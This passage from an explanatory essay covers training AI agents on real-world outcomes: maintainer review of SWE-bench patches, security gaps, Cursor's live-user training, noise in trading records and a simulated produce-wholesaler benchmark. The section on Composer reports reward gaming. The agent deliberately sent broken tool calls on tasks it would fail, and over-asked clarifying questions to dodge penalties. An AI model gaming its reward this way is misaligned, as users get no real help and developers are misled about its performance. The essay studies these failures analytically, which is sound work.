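Greenblatt broadly accepted the point. He replied that an agent limited to short pieces of work could still speed up AI research a great deal, and that AIs may soon be unusually good at picking up a project from written notes. The objection matters more for tasks outside software. A company's prices, products and hiring all depend on one another, so a manager can't assign them as separate tasks, as one could with failing tests. Some software is also hard to divide. Greenblatt notes that programs built around difficult algorithms, or around many processes running at once, are harder to write in small increments.

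*ProgramGym* (2026) builds training environments for agents from program-rebuilding tasks. But METR's staff found the MirrorCode tasks less representative than the ones they already used, according to a reply quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Maintainers of open-source projects read each proposed change (a pull request) and either merge it or send it back. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares their decisions with automatic test results. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

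METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 pull requests that AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know which changes came from an AI.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. METR treated this as the most a model could be expected to achieve and divided the models' approval rates by it, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this correction, the models' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

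Poor style was a common reason for rejection, but other rejected changes broke code elsewhere or did not properly fix the problem. Even when METR counted every change that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still about half of those from the tests.

The comparison disadvantages the models because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the change. METR also thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. But the comparison favors the models in that the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests.

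This March 2026 study improves on an earlier one in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The two studies can't be compared directly because their tasks differ too much in size. The human solutions averaged about 17 changed lines in the new study and over 500 in the old one.

METR found weak evidence that approval by maintainers was also improving more slowly than test results. The blog Entropic Thoughts argued from the same data that approval had not risen at all for over a year. The data cover only five models, which is too few to settle the question. METR's estimate of the trend shrinks and loses statistical significance without the one model that was not the best available at its release.

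All five models are now old. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tested newer ones on its own benchmark, FrontierCode (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects listed what they would require before merging a change, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. A change that breaks any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures show that a gap remained in mid-2026, but stronger models have appeared since, so they don't show how large it is today.

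The reviewers' decisions cover qualities that the tests leave out, but each decision is a noisy training signal, since maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes their projects had already accepted. Approval is also not quite a real-world result, because a maintainer who approves a change after reading it is judging it before seeing how it turns out, much like the chef who rates a recipe without tasting the cake.

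### Faults that surface later

Reviewers and users can miss faults that appear only in production. Security is the clearest example, because an insecure program may work perfectly until somebody attacks it. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports tests by the security company Endor Labs on real-world coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the functional tests 82.1% of the time but the security tests only 34.1%, compared with 67.6% and 20.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates rose by about 14 points, so the newer model writes safer code, but the gap between the two rates stayed at about 48 points. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in finding such gaps.

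Ease of maintenance takes even longer to observe. One FrontierCode task requires a new function that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the screen. The output today is what the maintainer wanted, so a test that compares outputs would pass it. But if another programmer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the file and the rest would still go to the screen.

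Software teams can turn some late signals into early ones. Once an attack has revealed a security hole, a programmer can write a test that checks every later attempt for it in seconds. Lu and colleagues similarly turned some of the maintainers' requirements into automatic tests, and they had a language model grade the code for qualities such as readability. This is an advantage of software, but somebody has to recognise a fault before anyone can write a test for it.

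To train an AI directly on how easy its code is to maintain, a developer would have to wait until people tried to change the code, then decide how much of their difficulty came from one edit among thousands.

### Training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on how its users react. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

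0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its model and collect the data for the next round of training. It works this quickly because the training method requires users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, not an older version's.

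The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, and most of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer suggestions that they would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Before releasing the new version, it runs benchmarks to make sure that nothing has become much worse.

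Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. Training Composer 1.5 in this way led to a 2.28% rise in the measure of how often its edits stayed in the codebase and a 3.13% drop in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error, but they show that a company can train a working agent on its users' reactions without first having a checker for their requests.

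Jackson and colleagues call the reward noisy and report that training needs large batches of data to make progress. Cursor has enough users to supply them, and it gets most reactions within an hour. The company expects slower reactions as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. Reactions will then be fewer, but each should be more informative because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

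### A real outcome can still be a proxy

Composer twice learned to raise its score without doing better work. One case involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files and run programs. Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, and so avoided the negative reward.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If it succeeds at six of ten tasks and fails at four, its average reward is 0.2. If it instead sends a broken call on the four tasks it would have failed, only the six successes count and its average rises to 1, though users get no more help. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

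In the other case, Composer learned to respond to risky requests by asking the user to clarify them. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A question is sometimes the right response, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer was never penalized for asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

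In both cases, Cursor wanted solved problems but measured how users responded to the attempts its system counted. The rewards came from real interactions, and no judge was mistaken about the code. A measured outcome is a proxy if it can improve while the thing people want does not. Profit is also a proxy, since a company can raise this year's profit by neglecting repairs.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating easier to catch. A model that cheats on a simulated benchmark just gets a higher score, but real users object when their work doesn't get done. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and engineers can treat each attempt to game it as a bug report.

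Their two cases partly support this, since Cursor found and corrected both. But users can object only to faults they notice. An hour after accepting an edit, a programmer may be entirely satisfied with it even if it has a hidden security hole, or if its warnings will break when somebody changes the program next year. Training on users' reactions would reward both edits. Adding more users wouldn't help, because none of them would see the fault while the reward is being collected.

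Cursor's corrections also depended on its engineers' own idea of good work. They knew that a coding agent should edit code, so they saw a falling rate of edits as a problem even though the score looked fine. With a new version every five hours, they could spot the trend and change the reward within days. If each round of results took a year, the trend might not be clear for two or three years, and the company would have been acting on the model's decisions all that time.

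## Noise: how many market results it takes to tell skill from luck

Cursor can tolerate a noisy reward because it averages the reactions of a huge number of users. Financial markets give a more exact score, because every completed trade ends in a profit or loss at public prices and nobody has to judge the reasoning behind it. A small trade barely moves the price, so developers can also use old price records to score trades that nobody made, whereas a company can't score its untried strategies this way. But luck often makes a careless purchase profitable or a well-researched one unprofitable, so a single result is very weak evidence about the decision behind it.

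### How long a track record has to be

Investors often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = average yearly return above the risk-free rate ÷ standard deviation of that return

The risk-free rate is what a fund's money would have earned in a safe investment such as short-term government bonds. A fund that beats this rate by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If its returns follow a bell curve, it will do worse than the bonds in about 31% of years.

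To test for skill, an investor compares the average return with the likely error in that average. If the standard deviation of one year's return is s, the error after T years is s ÷ √T. Dividing the average return by this error gives a figure called the t-statistic:

t = average return ÷ (s ÷ √T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

Statisticians usually look for a t-statistic of at least 2, because a trader with no skill gets that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. A skilled trader's results also depend on luck, so being reasonably sure of reaching 2 takes about twice as long as reaching it on average.

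| True Sharpe ratio | Years until t averages 2 | Years for an 80% chance that t reaches 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Making more separate decisions shortens the time it takes to tell skill from luck, but recording returns daily instead of yearly doesn't. A year gives about 252 daily results instead of one, but each day's expected profit is so small compared with its random movement that the two effects cancel.

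Suppose a skilled trader picks correctly 52% of the time and an unskilled one 50%. After n independent picks, luck typically shifts the success rate by 0.5 ÷ √n. For a two-sided 5% test to have an 80% chance of detecting the skill, the gap of 0.02 has to be about 2.8 times that error:

n = (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02)² = 4,900

At one independent pick per trading day, that takes 19 years. A trader who was right 60% of the time would need only about 200 picks, but few people expect to find a trader that accurate.

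### Why a thousand trades can count as ten

A developer could try to avoid the wait by running many trades or many agents at once. But trades made at the same time share the same market, and when prices fall across the board, good and bad purchases lose money together. If N results have an average correlation of r (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together), they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

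effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 1,000 trades and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent trades is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. A million such trades would also give about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

Copies of the same model can be especially hard to treat as separate traders. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money. Of the 50 agents running on Opus 5.5, 46 bought shares in the chipmaker TSM on the first day. Some agents could read each other's messages, but five that couldn't communicate with anyone still bought TSM at the same price in the same second.

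The same thing happens when users run the agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of cryptocurrency traders. In one, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. In the other, the company studied 6,400 completed positions over 47 days and found that treating them as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of results, the 6,400 positions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.04 between positions opened on the same day is enough to explain this.

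Correlation between trades also weakens one of the fleet's own comparisons. Over four days in August 2026, its agents made a profit on 41% of 353 trades, while ordinary traders on the same exchange did so on 50% of theirs. If the trades were independent, the gap would be about 3.4 standard errors. Allowing for correlation makes the standard error 2.5 times as large, which reduces the gap to 1.4 standard errors, and luck could easily produce a gap of that size. The fleet's losses over seven weeks are better evidence that it had no advantage.

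### Large orders and adapting rivals

A test suite gives the same answer however often a model uses it, but a large order changes the market price that determines its own score. In Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a simulation of past markets, the cost of this effect is

price impact = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily volume)

For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 0.01% of the day's volume costs an extra 0.02%, and an order for 1% costs an extra 0.2%. A strategy with an expected gain of 0.1% per trade would make money at the smaller size and lose it at the larger. A strategy that a model learns from small trades can therefore fail when it is used with more money.

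Leaving out such costs can also change which agent looks best. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* reports that the ranking of trading agents changed with the assumptions about how orders fill, and that it changed most in a short, volatile test with only two assets.

The other change comes from rival traders, who copy a strategy that works or trade ahead of it, which shrinks the profit. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier finance research which found that patterns in stock returns weaken after researchers publish them. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because they don't change the weather.

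Adaptation makes the slow tests worse, because the advantage may disappear before anyone can confirm it. If a strategy starts with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and loses half its average profit every four years, its expected t peaks at about 0.8 after seven years. It then falls because each later year adds as much noise as before but less profit, so the record never becomes convincing, however long the developer waits.

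### Live trials of language models

Most public trials are far too short to identify a skilled trader. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in autumn 2025, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Each model started with $10,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $4,126 to $12,231.

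In a second round, eight models traded US technology stocks in four contests. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. The founder said in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* that the winner, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer trial with real money on the prediction market Kalshi. *StockBench* (2025) tested models on four months of stock prices from after their training data ended, and most of the models did better than buying and holding the stocks.

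The last column of the table gives the Sharpe ratio a trader would need for t to average 2 by the end of each trial, calculated from the t formula and the trial's length.

| Trial | Length | Runs | Benchmark | Result | Sharpe ratio needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | About 2 weeks | 6 | Starting money | 2 made a profit | 10 |
| Alpha Arena, US stocks | 2 weeks | 32 | Starting money | 6 made a profit | 10 |
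| Fayaz and colleagues | 7 trading days | 200 | S&P 500 fund | 35 beat the fund | 12 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 days | 6 | Starting money | All lost 16–31% | 5 |
| *StockBench* | 4 months | Several models | Buying and holding, +0.4% | Most beat it | 3.5 |

Even four months of results is enough to tell skill from luck only for a trader with seven times the Sharpe ratio of the fund in the earlier example. A shorter record can mislead. In the Kalshi trial, one version of Grok was up 15.5% on 6 February, which would have looked like a success in a report published that day, but it was down 20% by 9 March.

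On another market, Polymarket, the same model won 71.4% of its settled bets. Zhang and colleagues present this as the highest rate in the study, but the model had made only 18 trades, so the likely error was at least 12 percentage points. Its account lost 1.85%. A win rate means little without the prices of the bets, because a bet that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar has to win more than 90% of the time to make a profit.

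Losses are easier to establish than skill because costs reduce the result of every trade. In Barton and colleagues' real-money fleet, each exchange of tokens cost 2.3%. An agent that exchanged its whole balance twenty times would lose about 37% to fees alone. In one Alpha Arena contest, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok only 158, according to Business Standard. The losing results are therefore fair evidence that these models traded too much, though many of them are now old.

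### Replaying the market many times

Wang got much more data by replaying three periods of US stock prices: the 2020 crash and recovery, the 2022 decline and most of 2026. Six models made weekly decisions about 56 large stocks in 91 runs. The simulation showed the models each headline only after its publication time, and many runs also hid the companies' names in case the models remembered what had happened.

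Wang then split the agents' returns into exposure, which comes from holding the market or a broad style of investment such as growth stocks, and alpha, which is what remains. In 2022, all six models lost less than the S&P 500 on average, mostly because they kept more than half their money in cash. This may also partly explain why *StockBench* found that the models' portfolios had smaller falls than the buy-and-hold portfolio.

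None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence that the agents lacked skill. The likely error in one run's alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year. With that much error, an agent that really earned an alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years of results for its t-statistic to average 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance. Luck also made the rankings unreliable. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

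The combined results are stronger evidence. Across all runs, the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents as a group probably added nothing by choosing stocks. Wang also scored 9,101 buying and selling decisions, and half of them succeeded. Detecting a 52% success rate takes only 4,900 independent decisions, but the runs shared only about 140 decision days. If decisions on the same day had a correlation of 0.1, the 9,101 would be equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones, which is too few. At a correlation of 0.01, they would be equivalent to about 5,600, which is just enough.

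Published backtests, which test a strategy on past prices, are mostly less careful. Zhang's audit covers 75 papers that tested language models on trading. Half deducted no trading costs, and the median test lasted 12 months. Over that period, a strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of 2 to distinguish skill from luck. The 13 papers that stated a Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion had a median of exactly 2.

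A t of 2 is also much weaker evidence of skill if somebody tried many strategies and reported the best. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one worthless strategy reaches 2 is 37% among 20 strategies and 90% among 100. Only 9% of the papers corrected for this. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) did so for strategies that language models discovered in searches of up to 100 candidates. Some made a profit on later data, but none could be distinguished from luck.

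### Training on market returns

Several groups have trained models on market results despite the noise. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters using Chinese financial news from July 2024 to June 2025. For each trading day, they wrote 15 versions of the prompt with different investment philosophies, and the model produced eight portfolios from each. The reward was how far a portfolio beat the Chinese stock index over the next ten trading days.

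A year of about 240 trading days gives nearly 29,000 scored portfolios this way, but only 24 non-overlapping ten-day periods. Because individual stocks also move for company-specific reasons, the year probably provides as much information as well over 24 independent results, but well under 29,000.

Sun and colleagues warn that a model trained on returns alone memorises the stocks that happened to do well and invents reasons for buying them. They therefore have another language model check whether the evidence, the reasoning and the decision agree, and give a score s between 0 and 1. A gain of r counts as r(0.5 + s), and a loss as r(2 − s). A 4% gain therefore counts as 5.6 if the reasoning is well supported (s = 0.9), but only 2.8 if it is poor (s = 0.2).

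The paper reports less reward hacking and better results on US stocks, which were not in the training data. However, the test lasted only four months, and the method brings back the kind of judge that a model can learn to exploit.

Other projects reduce the noise by changing what they reward. *Trading-R1* (2025) subtracts the market's return from the stock's, and *AlphaQuanter* (2025) blends returns over several periods. *FinSMART* (2026) trains on a stock's return on the day an article appears, because the next day's return is less closely tied to the news. The same-day return is less noisy, but it includes price movements from before anyone could have acted on the article. *Alpha-R1* (2025) calculates its market reward from a fixed model of four years of past data, so rivals' adaptation doesn't affect training, though it still affects the real market.

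### When training can average out the noise

Good decisions only need to score higher on average than bad ones for a model to learn from them, because many small updates in the right direction add up. The trainer doesn't have to prove that any particular trade was skilful. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this mathematically using J, the chance that a good answer gets a reward minus the chance that a bad one does. If J is above zero, the model in their analysis eventually learns as much as it would from a perfect checker. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

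If good trades make money 52% of the time and bad ones 50%, J is 0.02. A model can then still learn, but roughly 50 times more slowly than with a perfect checker, even before counting the random error in each update. Rad and colleagues confirmed the change at J = 0 by adding artificial errors to the rewards for programming tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much noise real training tolerates. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training can work even when the verifier makes some mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that an earlier result looked robust to noise because its supposedly wrong data included correct answers. Both papers concern tasks with a checker, so neither establishes how much noise training on market results can tolerate.

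Averaging works only if the noise keeps changing. If a developer trains a model on the same year of prices over and over, the same stocks are lucky every time, and the model can memorise them. More passes through the data make the memorisation worse.

The training algorithm also has to preserve differences in average return. Suppose it compares holding cash with a trade that gains 1% on nine days out of ten and loses 15% on the tenth. The trade loses 0.6% a day on average. But if the algorithm divides each return's difference from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation, as Sun and colleagues do, the trade's advantage in this two-way comparison is +1 on nine days and −1 on the tenth. This advantage averages +0.8, so training pushes the model towards the losing trade. The same division rewarded overconfidence in the forecasting example.

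Very frequent trading can produce new results quickly. A firm with 1,000 independent trades a day would have 4,900 within a week. But quick trades usually have small gains. If a trader is right 52% of the time and wins or loses the same amount each time, the average gain is only 4% of that amount. Wang charges at least 0.05% for each purchase or sale, or 0.1% for both, so prices would have to move by at least 2.5% per trade to cover the cost. Few large stocks move that much in a minute. Firms with much lower costs can trade faster, but what they learn about the next minute may not help with decisions whose results take a year to appear.

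Comparing actions under the same market conditions removes noise without extra waiting. If the market falls 3% and all eight of a model's portfolios lose money, the one that lost least still gets a positive advantage. Old price records make this comparison possible without restoring the market to an earlier state. In Wang's median run, the market and broad investment styles explained about two-thirds of the variation in daily returns, so removing them would cut the required number of years by about two-thirds. The 23 years calculated above already includes this reduction.

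The comparison is also limited to orders too small to affect the price. If the eight portfolios each included a very large purchase of the same stock, the old records wouldn't show how far one such purchase would have pushed up the price.

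## Delay: tracing an organisation's results back to decisions

More independent results can eventually separate skill from luck, but they don't shorten the wait for each result. If quarterly profit is the score, a developer could run a thousand companies at once and would still get all the scores at the end of the quarter. If each policy update depends on a new 90-day result, the developer can make only about four updates a year, however many companies take part.

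### Four updates a year

Each update lets a model practise from a slightly better starting point, so it learns less from a thousand scores in one batch than from the same scores spread over many rounds. R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps. That many updates would take about six years at Cursor's pace of one every five hours, and 2,600 years at one per quarter. A capable model may need far fewer. In one study of a simulated business, four updates changed a model's behaviour.

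A developer could also stagger the companies by starting a new group every week. After the first quarter, results would arrive weekly and allow 52 updates a year, but they would always come from a policy about 13 weeks old. An algorithm can correct for this by giving more weight to attempts that the current policy would be more likely to make than the old one. These weights become extreme over a long attempt. If the current policy is 1% more likely to make each of 1,000 decisions, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and one company can outweigh thousands of others. Developers usually cap the weights, which makes the correction inexact.

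### Evidence that an agent's own choices hide

A longer wait also allows more decisions between a cause and its effect, which makes credit assignment harder. Suppose a wholesaler delivers too little lettuce to a restaurant in week 2, raises its prices in week 3 and changes suppliers in week 4. In week 5 the restaurant starts ordering less. The missing lettuce caused the fall in orders, but the fall comes right after the change of supplier. An algorithm that scores the quarter as a whole gives all three decisions the same credit.

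The company's records may also lack the evidence that would settle the question. If a shop runs out of potatoes at midday, its records show the potatoes it sold but not the customers who left without any. A simple correction assumes that customers arrive at a steady rate:

estimated demand = amount sold × opening hours ÷ hours in stock

A shop that sells 9 kg in a 16-hour day but has empty shelves for 8 of those hours probably had demand for about 18 kg. An agent that ignores those empty hours and orders whatever it sold the day before will order 9 kg, sell 9 kg and order 9 kg again. Its forecasts will match its sales every day, so they will seem correct however many records it collects.

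The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such situations wicked learning environments, where feedback is missing or misleading. He contrasted them with kind environments, where feedback is plentiful, accurate and directly related to the decision. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) classifies random error as compatible with a kind environment, because the information people learn from still roughly matches what they will face later. Missing data makes an environment wicked, and a larger sample with the same gap may not help.

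Their example of a wicked environment is a New York physician with a reputation for spotting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. His predictions therefore always came true, and they would have earned an excellent Brier score, which measures how closely forecasts match outcomes.

### A simulated produce wholesaler

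An agent can learn from its results without waiting for a training update, by keeping notes and changing its decisions during the quarter, as a human manager would. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses a simulator called SMB Bench to test how well current models do this.

In a 90-day simulation, a language model buys produce for a wholesaler that sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering customers. The model starts a new conversation each morning, and its notebook is the only record of its earlier thoughts. It can search the business records, read suppliers' offers and place orders. It can also protect a customer against shortages, in which case the simulator buys any missing produce locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The score is the change in the business's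 value over the 90 days.

The 18 tasks are six businesses, each run under three conditions. In normal quarters, a missed delivery doesn't affect a customer's later orders. In customer-loss quarters, a customer whose deliveries are 10% short for three weeks cuts its order volume by two-thirds. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The three conditions look identical on the first day, so the model can only find out which one it faces from what happens later.

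Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on every task and obtained scores for 859 of the 864 quarters. They compared the models with a fixed buying rule that orders enough to cover expected demand and the delivery time, plus a buffer of a day and a half. The table gives average profit per quarter for the rule and some of the models.

| Buyer | All 18 tasks | 6 normal tasks | 12 changed tasks |
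| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

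Only the top three models beat the rule on average, and none beat it in every run. A scripted buyer that follows expert wholesalers' practices, including protecting every customer from the first day, earned $10,795.

Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the rule in normal quarters but fell almost $8,000 behind it when conditions changed. Both faced the same supplier failure, so the unavoidable losses from it don't explain the gap. The people who wrote the rule had already solved part of the problem, because it corrects its sales figures for the hours when shelves were empty.

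### Noticing a cause and acting on it

A model could lose money because it never finds the cause of its losses, or because it finds the cause but doesn't change its decisions. Bansal and colleagues read the notes of nine of the models to separate these failures. They found 136 cases in which a model wrote a numerical demand forecast for a product. In 107 of them (78.7%), it then stocked less than 60% of that forecast. After broccoli sold out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and proposed a modest increase, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

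The simulator can replay a quarter with one decision changed, so it can be used to measure the value of acting on such notes. Bansal and colleagues took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should restock. The models had raised their orders in only 8 of them. Replaying these cases with the orders from the notes increased the value of the quarter by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

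The models had more trouble explaining lost customers than empty shelves. Across the nine models, missed deliveries reduced later orders in 323 quarters. In 69 of these (21.4%), the model wrote that its own missed deliveries had caused the fall in orders. It also protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time, while orders from its unprotected customers fell by more than 80%. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on protection until day 71.

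These percentages exaggerate the failure somewhat. By day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, GPT-6 Astra was already protecting 93.5% of its customers' products and Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all of them, so both had few missed deliveries to explain and little or no protection left to add. The notes are also an incomplete record of why a model acted. But Bansal and colleagues found little adaptation in a separate comparison too. They measured how much each model extended its protection between day 14 and day 88 in customer-loss quarters and in normal ones. None of the nine clearly extended its protection more when it could actually lose customers.

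Grok's notes show how a delay can mislead a careful reader. In one customer-loss quarter, it concluded from eight days of history that missed deliveries didn't reduce orders, and planned to leave protection off until it saw evidence that they did. Its notes on the last day still listed the question as unverified. Grok had reached the same conclusion in a normal quarter, where the conclusion was true.

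In the clearest success, Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2 and left four unprotected, which unintentionally set up a controlled experiment. By day 10, orders from the four unprotected customers had fallen by 40–50%, while the other two were still ordering as much as before. The model detected the difference and protected the remaining four that morning.

### Training from the same morning

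Bansal and colleagues then tried to train these skills into an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They used four of the businesses for training, a fifth for development and a sixth for one final test.

The method relies on the simulator restoring an earlier moment exactly. The trainer picks a morning between day 60 and day 85 from a recorded quarter that another model played, and the simulator recreates it, including the stock, the cash and the customers' moods. Qwen then plays the rest of the quarter four times. All four runs start from the same state and have the same luck, so any difference in profit comes from what Qwen did after that morning.

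Each continuation scores 1 if it finishes properly and earns more than the original recorded run, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares these one-bit scores within the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group average

If one continuation in four wins, its advantage is +3 and each of the others gets −1. As in mathematics, the model learns nothing if all four win or all four lose. The next table shows four continuations from the restored day 60 of a recorded run that had lost $3,632.

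| Produce ordered in first three days | Missed deliveries, day 60 onwards | Emergency purchases, day 60 onwards | Profit for the quarter | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,364 kg | 19.4 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 | +1 |
| 956 kg | 29.5 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 | +1 |
| 667 kg | 109.7 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 | −1 |
| 642 kg | 60.0 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 | −1 |

Dollar scores worked badly, even though they keep information that the one-bit score discards. Crashed runs scored about −$65,000, so whenever one of the four continuations crashed, the other three looked excellent by comparison, even if they had all done worse than the recorded run. When Bansal and colleagues trained on dollar scores from the same 16 mornings, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% for the one-bit score. The two training methods also calculated the advantage differently, so the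 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

The training consisted of four updates on 64 continuations and cost about $606 in computing. The trained and untrained models each played 12 quarters on the sixth business with identical instructions. The trained model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter and the untrained one $5,984, an improvement of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133. The 95% interval runs from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better, so the test doesn't establish that training raised profit.

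The model's behaviour changed more clearly than its profit. It switched customer protection off an average of 5.8 times per quarter before training and once per quarter after, although a single quarter with 31 reversals in two days probably accounts for much of that difference. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12. If those four quarters had been distributed at random among the 24, the trained model would have had one or none about 30% of the time. The model recognised that sales understate demand when shelves are empty about as often before training (84.7%) as after (85.6%), so training seems to have helped it apply knowledge it already had.

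Better instructions may have contributed more than training. The researchers did much of the learning from outcomes themselves, by drawing rules from the training businesses' records. When they gave these rules to the untrained model, its average result on the fifth business rose from a loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, partly because fewer runs crashed. Training added another $1,203, well within the margin of error, and that gain depended on a $25,000 penalty for one crashed run. The untrained model also won under the selection rule the researchers had declared in advance.

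Consistent protection also exposed a new problem with spending on emergency produce. On the sixth business, the trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on it, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. Nearly 90% of the trained model's spending went on produce it could have bought earlier from ordinary suppliers on credit. Bansal and colleagues suspect the cause was one of their own instructions, which told the model to keep stocks small enough to sell before shops marked the produce down.

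The study is a fair demonstration that a model can learn from delayed results in a simulator. But a real wholesaler can't restart from the morning of day 60 four times with the same customers and weather. It would see one continuation and have nothing to compare it with. The simulator also removed the wait for results. Even in the simulator, training covered only the last 5 to 30 days of a quarter, and Bansal and colleagues leave earlier starting points to future work. All three work for Oro AI, which is in this business and so has a commercial interest in the result.

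### Other simulated companies and a real shop

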